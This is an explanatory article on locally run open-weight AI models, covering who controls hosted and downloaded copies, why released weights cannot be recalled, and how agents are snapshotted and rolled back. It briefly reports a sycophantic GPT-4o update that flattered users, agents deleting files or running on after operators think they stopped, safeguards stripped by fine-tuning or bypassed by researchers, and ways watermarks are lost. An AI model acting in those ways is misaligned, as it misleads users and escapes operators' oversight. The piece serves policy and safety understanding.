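# Locally run AI models: copying, snapshots, rollback and the loss of outside control

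## What a locally run model consists of, and who controls each part

A locally run AI model runs on a machine its user controls, such as a laptop, a workstation or a company's own server. Most people use hosted models instead. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to a data centre, where the company that trained the model, its developer, computes the answer and sends it back. The customer never holds a copy of the model. A local user starts by downloading one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI have all published models that anyone may copy, and whoever has a copy can run it without an account or an internet connection, and without telling the developer. That person or organisation, the operator, gains powers over the system that a customer of a hosted service lacks, and the developer gives up most of the powers it had.

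### The parts of the system

The largest part of a locally run model is its weights, a file of numbers set during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, the weights allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The more familiar term "open source" usually does not apply, because the developer keeps the training code and data private.

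The file does nothing until a program called an inference engine loads the weights into memory and runs the model. Llama.cpp is a common engine on laptops, and vLLM is common on servers. The engine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

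A model's context is the text it is working from at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. The engine also needs intermediate results for each token of the context, and it keeps them in memory in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes a number, each token needs 80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB. If the cache is lost, the engine can rebuild it from the weights and the context, which takes time but loses no information.

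Conversations don't alter the weights. After a thousand of them, the file is still bit-for-bit identical to the one that was downloaded. A chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation does so because the program around it saved some text and put it back into the context. That text is stored in ordinary files, which the operator can copy, edit or delete. The weights change only if somebody trains the model further, a separate process that normally writes a new file.

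An agent has more parts than a model alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a model inside a tool-using loop with persistent memory and external resources, and attributes the resulting capability to this surrounding program as much as to the model. On a local machine, such an agent typically has memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next, and a workspace, the folder of documents or code it is working on. It also has credentials, the passwords and access keys it uses to log in elsewhere, and live connections to mail, a code repository or a bank. The operator holds all the files, but even an agent that runs entirely on the operator's hardware may depend on outside services. The service that issued an access key can cancel it, and anything the agent does through a connection has effects on someone else's computer.

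### One request by two routes

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to look for weaknesses in a piece of network software. The request reaches the developer's servers with an account or access key attached. The developer may already know who the customer is, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists bank-style identity checks among the controls that hosting makes possible. The developer can refuse the request if the account has sent too many, and a filter can check the text for forbidden purposes. The developer's software then puts its standing instructions, the system prompt, before the question and chooses which version of the model will answer. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also log both sides of the exchange, look for patterns across many accounts, and close this account later.

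On a local machine, a question typed into a chat window goes to the inference engine, which adds the operator's system prompt, if there is one, then computes the answer and displays it. No message leaves the machine, so the developer cannot log, count, filter or refuse requests in transit. The developer can still influence the answers through the weights. If training taught the model to decline certain requests, the downloaded copy may keep declining them until someone retrains it. Operators can install their own filters and logs, and can also switch them off.

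Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer that hosts its model can do after release: monitor, set rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They conclude that once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all of these powers over it. The table extends the comparison to the operator and public authorities.

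| Control | Developer, hosted model | Developer, downloaded copy | Operator of the copy | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Can log every request and answer | Receives no data | Can log everything or nothing | Hosted: can seek the developer's logs. Local: must first find the machine |
| Rate limits | Sets them for each account | Cannot set any | Sets its own, up to the speed of the hardware | Hosted: can press one company to set them. Local: must deal with each operator |
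| Updates | Changes the model for all users at once | Can publish a new version but not install it | Installs it, ignores it or returns to the old one | Hosted: one order can reach every user. Local: each operator has to comply |
| Revoking access | Closes the account | Can end its own distribution; existing copies still run | Decides who may use the machine | Hosted: can act through the developer. Local: can forbid use, but usually has no technical switch |
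| Stopping | Shuts down the service | Has no means in an ordinary release | Ends the program or cuts the power | Hosted: can go to one company. Local: has to reach the operator or the machine |
| Deleting | Deletes its own weights and logs | Has no means in an ordinary release | Deletes its own copy, not anyone else's | Hosted: can go to one company. Local: would have to trace every copy |

What an authority can actually order depends on the law of the place. The table shows only whom it would have to reach.

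The row on updates involves a trade-off. A host can give a repair to every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. A host can also change the model without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose after deployment, excluded unpublished system prompts and internal routing because outsiders cannot observe them. A downloaded copy stays as it is. The UK's AI Security Institute considers it a benefit of open weights that users can build on something the provider cannot alter or shut down, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An organisation can keep using and training the version it has even if the developer publishes no more, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, though weights alone do not let it rebuild the model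 on different data. The operator also becomes responsible for security, software updates and legal compliance, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

For public authorities, the main difference is that locally run models are harder to find. Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that existing rules presume AI runs in data centres, where an inspector can at least find it. In his survey, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the moment of use and found that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. However, his ratings cover large commercial providers, and he treats local use as a gap in coverage.

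Open-weight models are not always run locally, however. Many people use them through a commercial host, which can log and limit customers' use or cut them off, much as a developer would, even though the model's developer has no say in these decisions. How often people rely on a host depends largely on how much hardware the model needs.

### Which models fit on which machines

The memory that the weights take up follows from a short formula:

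size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights file. Developers often store each one in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits, in some cases as few as 3, according to Sokhansanj, with some loss of quality that is acceptable for ordinary tasks. A model with 120 billion parameters takes 240 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 60 GB at 4. The key-value cache takes additional memory.

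| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | A well-equipped laptop, or one high-end gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor, or a desktop machine with 128 GB of shared memory |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | At least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors |

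Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and often leave some layers at higher precision. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) reports that the programmer Simon Willison ran the Qwen model on a MacBook Pro from a 20.9 GB file. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September 2026 article on a later edition of the Mozilla report. Kimi K3 needs at least eight processors, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it has 64 or more. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, falls between these sizes. It needs at least 180 GB and fits on a single B300, another of Nvidia's data-centre processors.

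Mixture-of-experts models are easier to run on smaller machines because they use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. The "A3B" in the Qwen name stands for 3 billion active parameters. The machine must still store all of the weights, but the engine can keep part of them in ordinary memory, which costs far less than the memory on a graphics card.

Only organisations that own or rent a powerful server can run the strongest open-weight models locally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that serving and retraining a frontier open-weight model takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the danger of misuse among well-resourced actors. Renting also gives an outsider some control, because the cloud company can switch off the machine even if it never looks at what runs there.

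### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap in late 2026 is between three and six months on broad measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, put the average at four months in May 2026, equivalent to 8 points on its combined index of test results. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer measurement, taken on 3 December. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but the count rises by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure taken just after a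 release makes open models look better. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Open-weight models are further behind closed ones on some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on hacking and security tasks and finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on those tasks, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to October 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute had found a lag of about four months on short cyber tasks and about seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. It treated the second result as weaker because it rested on fewer scenarios. Benchmarks may also understate the gap in daily use. Interconnects, a newsletter, judges in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that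 closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

These estimates use the best open-weight model of any size, which most operators cannot run. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI earlier estimated that models running on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before, but warned that small models are more often tuned to particular tests. For someone with one card at home, the practical lag is probably closer to a year than to three months.

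### Three losses of control

Writers on this subject use "losing control" for three different events, which can occur separately.

The developer loses control over its model when it publishes the weights, even if every operator behaves well and every copy works as intended. The loss is hard or impossible to reverse.

Public authorities lose control over how the model is used. Their laws may still apply to the operator, but no single company holds the records and can cut off the service. How much control they lose depends on the hardware. A cluster of 64 processors needs a building, a power supply and a chip seller, all of which an authority can find, while a laptop with a 21 GB file on it looks like any other laptop.

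The operator can lose control over an agent, for instance when it deletes the wrong files, spends money it should not have, or keeps working after the operator believes it has stopped. An operator who runs the agent locally can cut the power, inspect every file and go back to an earlier saved state, while a hosted service seldom lets a customer do all of these. But the developer of a hosted model might notice the misbehaviour before the operator does and suspend the account, whereas nobody else is monitoring a local agent if its operator is asleep or careless.

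It is unclear whether open release makes this last kind of failure more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss-of-control risks out of their list of dangers that open weights amplify, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release worsens them. They say they will add these risks if such evidence appears. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, itself publishes open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that decentralised release makes a model's spread, use and effects harder to track, so evidence of runaway local agents would be slow to appear even if there were many of them.

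## Copying: why a released model cannot be recalled

A developer can withdraw an open-weight model by deleting its download page, but this ends only the developer's own distribution. A recall would also remove the copies that people already hold, and the developer has no reliable way to do that. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot close an open model again. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies download as the point after which other people can modify, host and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight.

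### From the first download to a merged model

Suppose a developer uploads a weights file to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At first there is one public copy, and both the developer and Hugging Face know where it is. When someone downloads the file, Hugging Face can log the transfer and add it to a public count. But neither Hugging Face nor the developer learns whether that person deleted the file the same evening or installed it on forty office computers.

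Some people who download the file publish it again. They set up these copies, called mirrors, for ordinary reasons, such as letting an installation program find everything it needs in one place. Each mirror has its own download count, so the developer's count no longer covers everyone who obtains the model. A company may also keep a mirror on its internal network, where only its staff can see it.

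Unaltered mirrors on public websites are fairly easy to find by their hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same hash, so a website can search its own storage for exact copies. This search misses quantized copies, because quantization changes almost every byte of the file, and therefore the hash, though the model answers much as before. Converting the file for a different inference engine also changes the hash. The person who made the new file knows which model it came from, but everyone else has only the name and description that person gave it.

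Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's behaviour as well as its file. An operator might train the model on legal documents, or on examples that teach it to stop refusing requests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The original developer can find some of these derivatives on public websites under recognisable names, but has no way to learn of those that their makers keep private.

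Merging combines the parameters of two or more models that have the same internal layout. The simplest method is to average them, so a parameter that is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in another becomes 0.25 in the merged model. If the developer of one of the original models withdraws it, the merged file remains, and that developer may not know it exists.

Anyone can upload the merged model under a new name, and someone else can download it and repeat the process. Tse and colleagues report that derivatives on sharing websites do not reliably keep the use restrictions of the models they came from. After a few re-uploads, the people who run the model may not know whose weights they have.

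### The arithmetic of deletion

Deleting the original page has no effect on any of these files. The copies disappear only if all their holders delete them. If there are n holders, and each independently deletes with probability p, then

chance that no copy survives = pⁿ

With 1,000 holders and a probability of 0.99, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The table gives the result for other numbers.

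| Holders | No copy survives if each deletes with probability 0.99 | Average copies left | No copy survives if each deletes with probability 0.999 | Average copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 100 | 0.005% | 10 |

One surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again, because copying a file loses nothing. The table also suggests that an obscure model with ten holders could vanish, though a popular one almost certainly could not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The number of holders is smaller, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. But if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, a single month would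 produce 3,000 holders. If each holder had a 0.99 probability of deleting the model, the chance that all of them did would be less than one in a trillion.

Real holders do not decide independently. They read the same news, and a cloud company could remove a file from thousands of customers' machines in one day, which would make complete deletion more likely than the formula implies. Complete deletion can also be less likely than the formula implies. If 990 of the 1,000 holders are certain to delete the file and the other 10 refuse, the average probability of deletion is still 0.99, but the chance of complete deletion is zero. A withdrawal can also prompt people to save a copy they would otherwise have discarded, because they know the official source is gone.

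### Two hosted models taken back

A company that hosts its model does not have this problem, because its customers never receive the file. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

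*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this episode with gpt-oss-120b, a release that the same company, OpenAI, could not have reversed. People downloaded that model three million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. At that rate, if OpenAI had taken three days to act on a fault, people would have downloaded the faulty version about 300,000 times. A corrected file would have reached only the operators who chose to install it.

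The US government tested central control more severely in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

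On Friday 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued it under its export-control powers and that it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

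The suspension lasted about 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the suspension the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Every Fable 5 user received this change when service returned, whether or not they wanted it.

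Anthropic complied with the order but argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". People who run downloaded weights do not face that risk, which may matter to a hospital or a foreign ministry that depends on a model.

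Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor, so this finding calls for some caution. If the finding is right, the government's order blocked one source of a capability that people could also get elsewhere, and no order to a single company could have disabled weights that operators had already downloaded.

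### VibeVoice, a model that outlived its withdrawal

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech tool, on 25 August 2025. It can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers and imitate a voice from a recorded sample. Microsoft took the code down eleven days later. *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, explains that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose.

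Microsoft also removed the larger of the two text-to-speech models from Hugging Face. According to the dates on AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page, another user had uploaded a full copy there on 4 September, the day before the removal. That page is itself a mirror, and in May 2026, eight months after the removal, it was distributing 17.6 GB of weights taken from the saved copy. People could still run the model after the code was removed, because volunteers had saved the code too. AEmotion Studio's software compresses the weights to 4 bits as it loads them, so the model needs about 8 GB of working memory and runs on an ordinary gaming card. In June 2026 *VibeVoice CoreAI* offered another version of the model on Hugging Face, compressed and converted for Apple computers.

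Microsoft had released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. AEmotion Studio says the licence still applies to copies released before the withdrawal. Whether any authority could order those copies destroyed is a separate legal question.

The mirror's page also makes the doubtful claim that the released weights contain all the safety precautions Microsoft lists: a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The weights cannot contain the log, because only a program that receives requests can record them. An operator who runs the weights with different code therefore has no such log. Microsoft could have trained the model to produce the notice and the watermark, or its code could have added them to the finished audio, in which case they too would disappear with a change of code.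 The page includes no test that would show which method Microsoft used.

VibeVoice is a single case, and Microsoft withdrew it only in part. The company kept offering the smaller text-to-speech model, which its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed in July 2026. Microsoft may have thought removing the larger weights and the code would be enough to discourage misuse. If it wanted the larger model out of circulation, a single upload before the deadline was enough to prevent that.

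### Finding and identifying copies

A developer that cannot recall its model might still try to find out where copies have gone. Most of the research addresses the narrower task of identifying a model that someone has already found. The techniques help an investigator who has a suspicious file, or who can send questions to a suspicious service, determine whose model it is. They do not reveal copies on private computers.

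A developer can put a fingerprint in a model's weights before release. One method is to train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. An investigator can then check for the fingerprint by asking the question in a chat window. Another method is to add a faint pattern of noise across the parameters and later test for it statistically, which requires access to the file itself. Some of these noise patterns survive many attempts at removal, but they remain vulnerable to attackers who combine several kinds of modification, and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The new model has its own parameters, so the pattern does not carry over.

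In one common design for watermarking a model's output, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before it picks each token, then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average and would occur by chance less than once in a million texts. A hosted service can watermark everything it sends out, but the operator of a local model controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the step out.

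Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the weights, so that the model favours the right tokens without help from the software, but these watermarks have so far been fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites tests in which they became undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing the parameters that matter least). People routinely make these changes to open-weight models for innocent reasons, and someone who compresses a model to fit a laptop may erase the watermark without knowing it was there. A watermark that survives shows only that some copy of the model generated the text, not who ran that copy or where.

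Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, which requires no preparation by the developer. This works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether two models came from separate training runs. Testing one pair takes little computation, but testing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A collection of 2,000 models needs about two million, and public websites may receive thousands of new models a day. Large-scale testing also produces false matches. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, comparing 5,000 unrelated uploads a day with a single model would produce about five false matches a day.

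The existing methods for building these trees also assume that each model has one parent, so they do not yet handle merged models. They work poorly on distilled models, which may have a different internal layout from the original, and on models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised. Tse and colleagues conclude that users can defeat both fingerprints and family trees with some effort, but that the methods make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. That seems a fair assessment for careless and honest users, but the methods are less reassuring against a capable group that expects an investigation.

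Download counts measure how fast a model spreads, but they include repeated downloads by the same person and leave out mirrors, copies on USB drives and transfers inside a company. A count also does not fall when people delete their files, so it cannot show whether a withdrawal worked.

Internet scans can find some of the computers running models. Inference engines can accept requests over a network, and some operators leave this service open to the internet, often by mistake. A scanning program tries large numbers of internet addresses and requests a list of models from any service that responds. It misses computers that accept no outside connections, such as a typical laptop behind a home router. The list shows whatever names the operator gave the models, so it is weak evidence of what is actually running. An operator who wants to avoid detection can block outside connections or rename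 the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of any technique for tracing a model or its derivatives in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some developers may have used such a technique without saying so.

Without such techniques, developers have to rely on indirect evidence of misuse. A company that hosts a similar model can see how people abuse it and guess that others do the same with downloaded copies. It can also watch the derivatives that appear on public websites. When a company hosts the model itself, it has direct evidence of misuse. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

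### Whether withdrawal still reduces use

Most people get software from the easiest source, so withdrawing a model might greatly reduce its use even though copies survive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer serving it. Someone curious to try VibeVoice, for example, may have found the page gone and given up.

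There is little evidence on how many people behave this way. Microsoft's notice gives no download figures for the model it removed. Its Hugging Face collection showed about 35,100 downloads for the smaller text-to-speech model, whose code Microsoft had taken down, and 649,000 for a real-time speech model that it still supported. The difference is consistent with people preferring models that are easy to run, but the real-time model is also smaller, faster and meant for a different purpose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing code.

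The easiest place to get a model may be a mirror rather than the developer's own page. AEmotion Studio set up its mirror because Microsoft had spread the VibeVoice models over several locations, and AEmotion Studio's software can now download all of them from one place. People who use that software may never visit Microsoft's page or learn that Microsoft withdrew one of the models. When a popular program downloads a model from a mirror, almost nothing changes for its users if the developer withdraws the model.

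Size probably matters more than any other factor in whether a released model can be withdrawn from use. A 17.6 GB model fits on a USB drive, so thousands of people can keep a copy. Kimi K3 needs a powerful server, so most of its users probably rely on a commercial host. If the main hosts stopped offering it, those users would lose access at once, even though the weights remained in circulation. Hosts and sharing websites can therefore limit access much more by withdrawing a model than the developer can alone. But they have to cooperate and be able to recognise the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

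Surviving copies also need upkeep. AEmotion Studio warns on its page that its version of a VibeVoice speech-recognition model runs only with older releases of a common software library. An operator can avoid this problem by saving the old software with the weights, but a casual user may not bother. A withdrawn model that nobody maintains will lose users over time, most of them to newer models.

How much a withdrawal helps depends on the kind of harm. If it persuades nine out of ten potential users to give up, it could prevent most of the fake voice messages that amateurs would have made with the model. It does little about a harm that requires only one skilled and determined group, because that group will find a copy. Tse and colleagues also point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users do not have to do it themselves.

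A developer that wants to exclude anyone therefore has to do so before it publishes the weights. In 2026, Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai then gave wider access through its own servers. It could still have stopped the release at that point, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

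## How a running model or agent is saved and restored

A copy of the weights preserves what a model learned in training but nothing about any particular run. To save a run, the operator makes a snapshot, a copy of the system's state at one moment. Many papers call this a checkpoint. A rollback restores the system to an earlier snapshot, and a fork starts two or more separate runs from the same snapshot. A useful snapshot can be as small as a short text file or as large as a complete virtual computer. Larger snapshots save more of an agent's work, but they usually take longer to make and still leave some things out.

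### Conversation text and the key-value cache

A plain chatbot can be restored almost entirely from the text of its conversation. The operator saves the system prompt and the messages, and can return to any earlier point by deleting everything after it. At four characters per token, which is typical for English, a conversation of 32,768 tokens is about 130 KB. A careful operator also saves the settings that control how the engine picks tokens, since the text does not include them.

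Restoring from text takes time because the engine first has to rebuild the key-value cache. At 300 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a laptop, rebuilding it for 32,768 tokens takes almost two minutes.

An operator can avoid the wait by saving the cache as well, but the cache is much larger than the text:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number

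For each token, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, divided among several heads that work in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, where the first 2 is for the key and the value. A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 4 GiB, roughly 30,000 times as much as its text.

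The llama.cpp server can save a conversation's cache to a file and load it later. This feature is off unless the operator names a folder with the option `--slot-save-path`. Llamafile, which bundles llama.cpp with a model, accepts the same option, according to its *cli arguments* page. By default, llama.cpp also keeps up to 8 GiB of cache in memory, enough for two conversations of the size above, but loses it when the program ends. MinIO's *llama.cpp + MemKV*, which documents the company's replacement for the file format, reports that llama.cpp rewrites the whole file at every save, so saving takes longer as the conversation grows.

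A saved cache works only with the model that produced it. After switching to a new version, the operator has to rebuild the cache from the text.

### Task progress and workspace files

An agent's state includes more than its conversation. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents run commands that delete files or install software, and that editing the conversation does not reverse these changes. To resume an agent properly, the operator also needs the files it was working on and a record of the steps it has finished.

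*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve systems that save and restore agents, and describes five in detail. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and Cline is a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor. E2B runs agents' commands in virtual machines.

| System | What a snapshot covers | When the system makes one | What a restore does |
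|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps, if the operator has turned saving on | Resumes from the latest or an earlier snapshot and runs all later steps again |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, after each completed task | Resumes from a chosen snapshot without repeating completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changing files or running a command it recognises as destructive, if the operator has turned saving on | Restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
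| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | By default, after file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the task history or both |
| E2B | A virtual machine's files and memory, including running programs | When the operator's code requests one | Starts a new virtual machine from the snapshot |

LangGraph and CrewAI do not save the project folder. If an agent built with either of them damages a file, restoring the agent's task progress does not repair the file.

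Hermes and Cline save files with Git, a program that records successive versions of files. They put the snapshots in a separate "shadow" repository to avoid disturbing the project's own history. Cline keeps its snapshots indefinitely. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and 500 MB in total, and it skips any file larger than 10 MB. It makes only one snapshot of a folder per turn of the conversation, so if the agent edits a file five times in one turn, the operator can recover the version from before the first edit but none of the versions in between.

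Cline conveniently lets an operator choose what to restore, but the operator can then combine files from one moment with a task history from another. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that always restores the two together. It saves the context and the workspace folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent goes back, the system restores the files, takes the earlier conversation from a log and adds a note about what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With both models, agents that could go back completed more tasks than agents that had to carry on from their mistakes or start over.

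None of these file-based methods saves a running program. In one test by Dong and colleagues, the operator had a copy of the files but still had to restart the agent and repeat its earlier commands. Recovery took 14.2 seconds on average, of which 4% was spent copying the files, 45% restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 51% repeating the commands.

### Process memory

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. Its memory may hold a half-finished calculation, a loaded index or text that the program has not yet written to disk. CRIU, an open-source tool for Linux, can freeze a process, write its memory to files and later resume the process from the same instruction. CRIU cannot by itself save the memory of a graphics processor, where most local models keep their weights and cache.

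*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) added this ability using new functions in Nvidia's and AMD's drivers. On an Nvidia graphics processor, the software first blocks new work and waits for current work to finish. If this takes more than 10 seconds, it gives up and tries to return everything to normal. Otherwise it freezes the rest of the program, and the driver copies the graphics memory into main memory. CRIU can then save the program to disk like an ordinary process. To restore the program, the software reads the files back into main memory, returns the graphics data to the graphics processor and lets the program continue.

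Software that saves a running model has to freeze the program's work on both the main processor and the graphics processor. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, restarts a graphics task that stops responding. If the saving software paused only that task, Ollama might treat the pause as a crash and restart it in the middle of the save.

Stoyanov and colleagues timed the method while training Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Saving took 77.4 seconds and restoring took 38.8 seconds. The snapshot was 55.9 GB, and 97% of it came from graphics memory. Training needs much more memory than answering questions, so a local chatbot would produce a smaller snapshot, but most of that snapshot would still duplicate the weights file. At 16 bits per parameter, this model's weights take up 16 GB, so a snapshot with a 4 GiB conversation cache would be about 20 GB, and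 only the cache would be new information. For a chat, it is usually better to save the cache alone.

Hardware also limits where a process snapshot can run. For many Nvidia programs, the new machine needs the same type and number of graphics processors in the same order. For example, a snapshot from a server with four A100 processors will not start on one with eight. When Stoyanov and colleagues published their work, the method could not save a model spread over several machines.

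### Virtual machines and DeltaBox

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, memory and disk. A full snapshot includes every program running on it, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance which file or process will matter. E2B briefly pauses the machine, saves its memory and files, and then resumes it. The operator can later start any number of new machines from that snapshot.

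The snapshot covers only what is inside the virtual machine. It leaves out remote services and, as Wu and colleagues note, any task history that the agent's framework stores elsewhere. The inference engine often runs outside the virtual machine so that several agents can share one graphics processor. In that case the snapshot also leaves out the model, and the engine has to rebuild the key-value cache from the conversation.

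Saving a virtual machine takes too long for an agent that returns to an earlier state every few steps. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to save only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the coding tasks they studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. For an agent using 500 MB of memory and 10 GB of files, those percentages would amount to 61 MB of memory and about 0.5 MB of files.

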